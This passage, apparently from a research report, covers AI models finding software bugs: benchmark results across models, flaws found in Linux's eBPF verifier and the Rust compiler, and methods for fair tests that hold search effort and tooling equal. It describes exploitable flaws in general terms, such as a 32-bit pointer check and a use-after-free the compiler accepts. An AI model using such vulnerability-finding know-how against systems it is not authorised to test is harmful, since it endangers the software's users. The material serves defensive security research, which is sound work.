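The study also bears on Provos's argument because it tested nine models with the same method. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. A better model can therefore find many more bugs with the same method and number of runs. Some of the improvement may be recall. The researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code, and newer models remembered some of them (Antipov, 2026, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*).

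Recall is less of a concern for the new bugs. Besides the 21 targets, the benchmark runs found 316 other bugs, of which 189 were already known or fixed. In separate searches of current software, the proof method found more than 100 errors in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before Linux runs them inside its core. One error, present since 2020, involved a rule that a certain pointer is never zero. The verifier applied the rule to a comparison that uses only 32 bits of the address. Those bits can all be zero in a nonzero 64-bit address, so the verifier could approve an unsafe program.

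The proof method also found several dozen errors in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that uses freed memory but that the compiler accepts. Recognising the error required noticing that the program has a reference to part of an array and that a later step frees that part before the program uses the reference. Carlini, who isn't a Rust expert, asked Rust developers to check the example before reporting it.

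Both targets have an unusually clear rule because part of their purpose is to reject unsafe programs, so testing them was more like the informed trials than the blind ones. A clear rule also makes findings easier to check, and an existing tool called Miri confirmed that the Rust program used freed memory. Other software seldom has rules this explicit. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers built an agent that infers rules from function names, comments and other documentation, then turns them into tests. These tests can provide a way to judge whether software behaves correctly when no other exists, but a wrongly inferred rule will produce false alarms.

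### Keeping search equal in a fair test

A test of how much reasoning or prior exposure matters has to hold the amount of search constant, because the number of attempts can change how large an effect appears. In a hypothetical example, each independent attempt by a model has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw on a familiar platform and a 1% chance on an unfamiliar one.

| Attempts per flaw | Familiar platform | Unfamiliar platform | Gap |
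|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 31 points |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 36 points |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates. Researchers who allowed 100 attempts would conclude that familiarity has a very large effect, while those who allowed 500 would find almost none, even with the same model. Researchers should therefore report the success rate per attempt for each flaw as well as the share of flaws eventually found. They should also set a fixed token budget, since one long run can contain as much search as several short ones.

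The tools and instructions also have to be the same for the familiar and unfamiliar platforms. A playbook raised GPT-5.4's detection rate without any change to the model, so providing one only for the familiar platform would exaggerate the effect of exposure. So would providing a list of memory functions or a person who suggests where to start.

Checks are harder to equalise, since sanitizers may work on only one of the platforms. Researchers could build equally strict checks for both platforms, or withhold automatic checks from both and have reviewers judge each report's accuracy without knowing which model or condition produced it. They should count the false alarms from every attempt, including those the harness would normally filter out.
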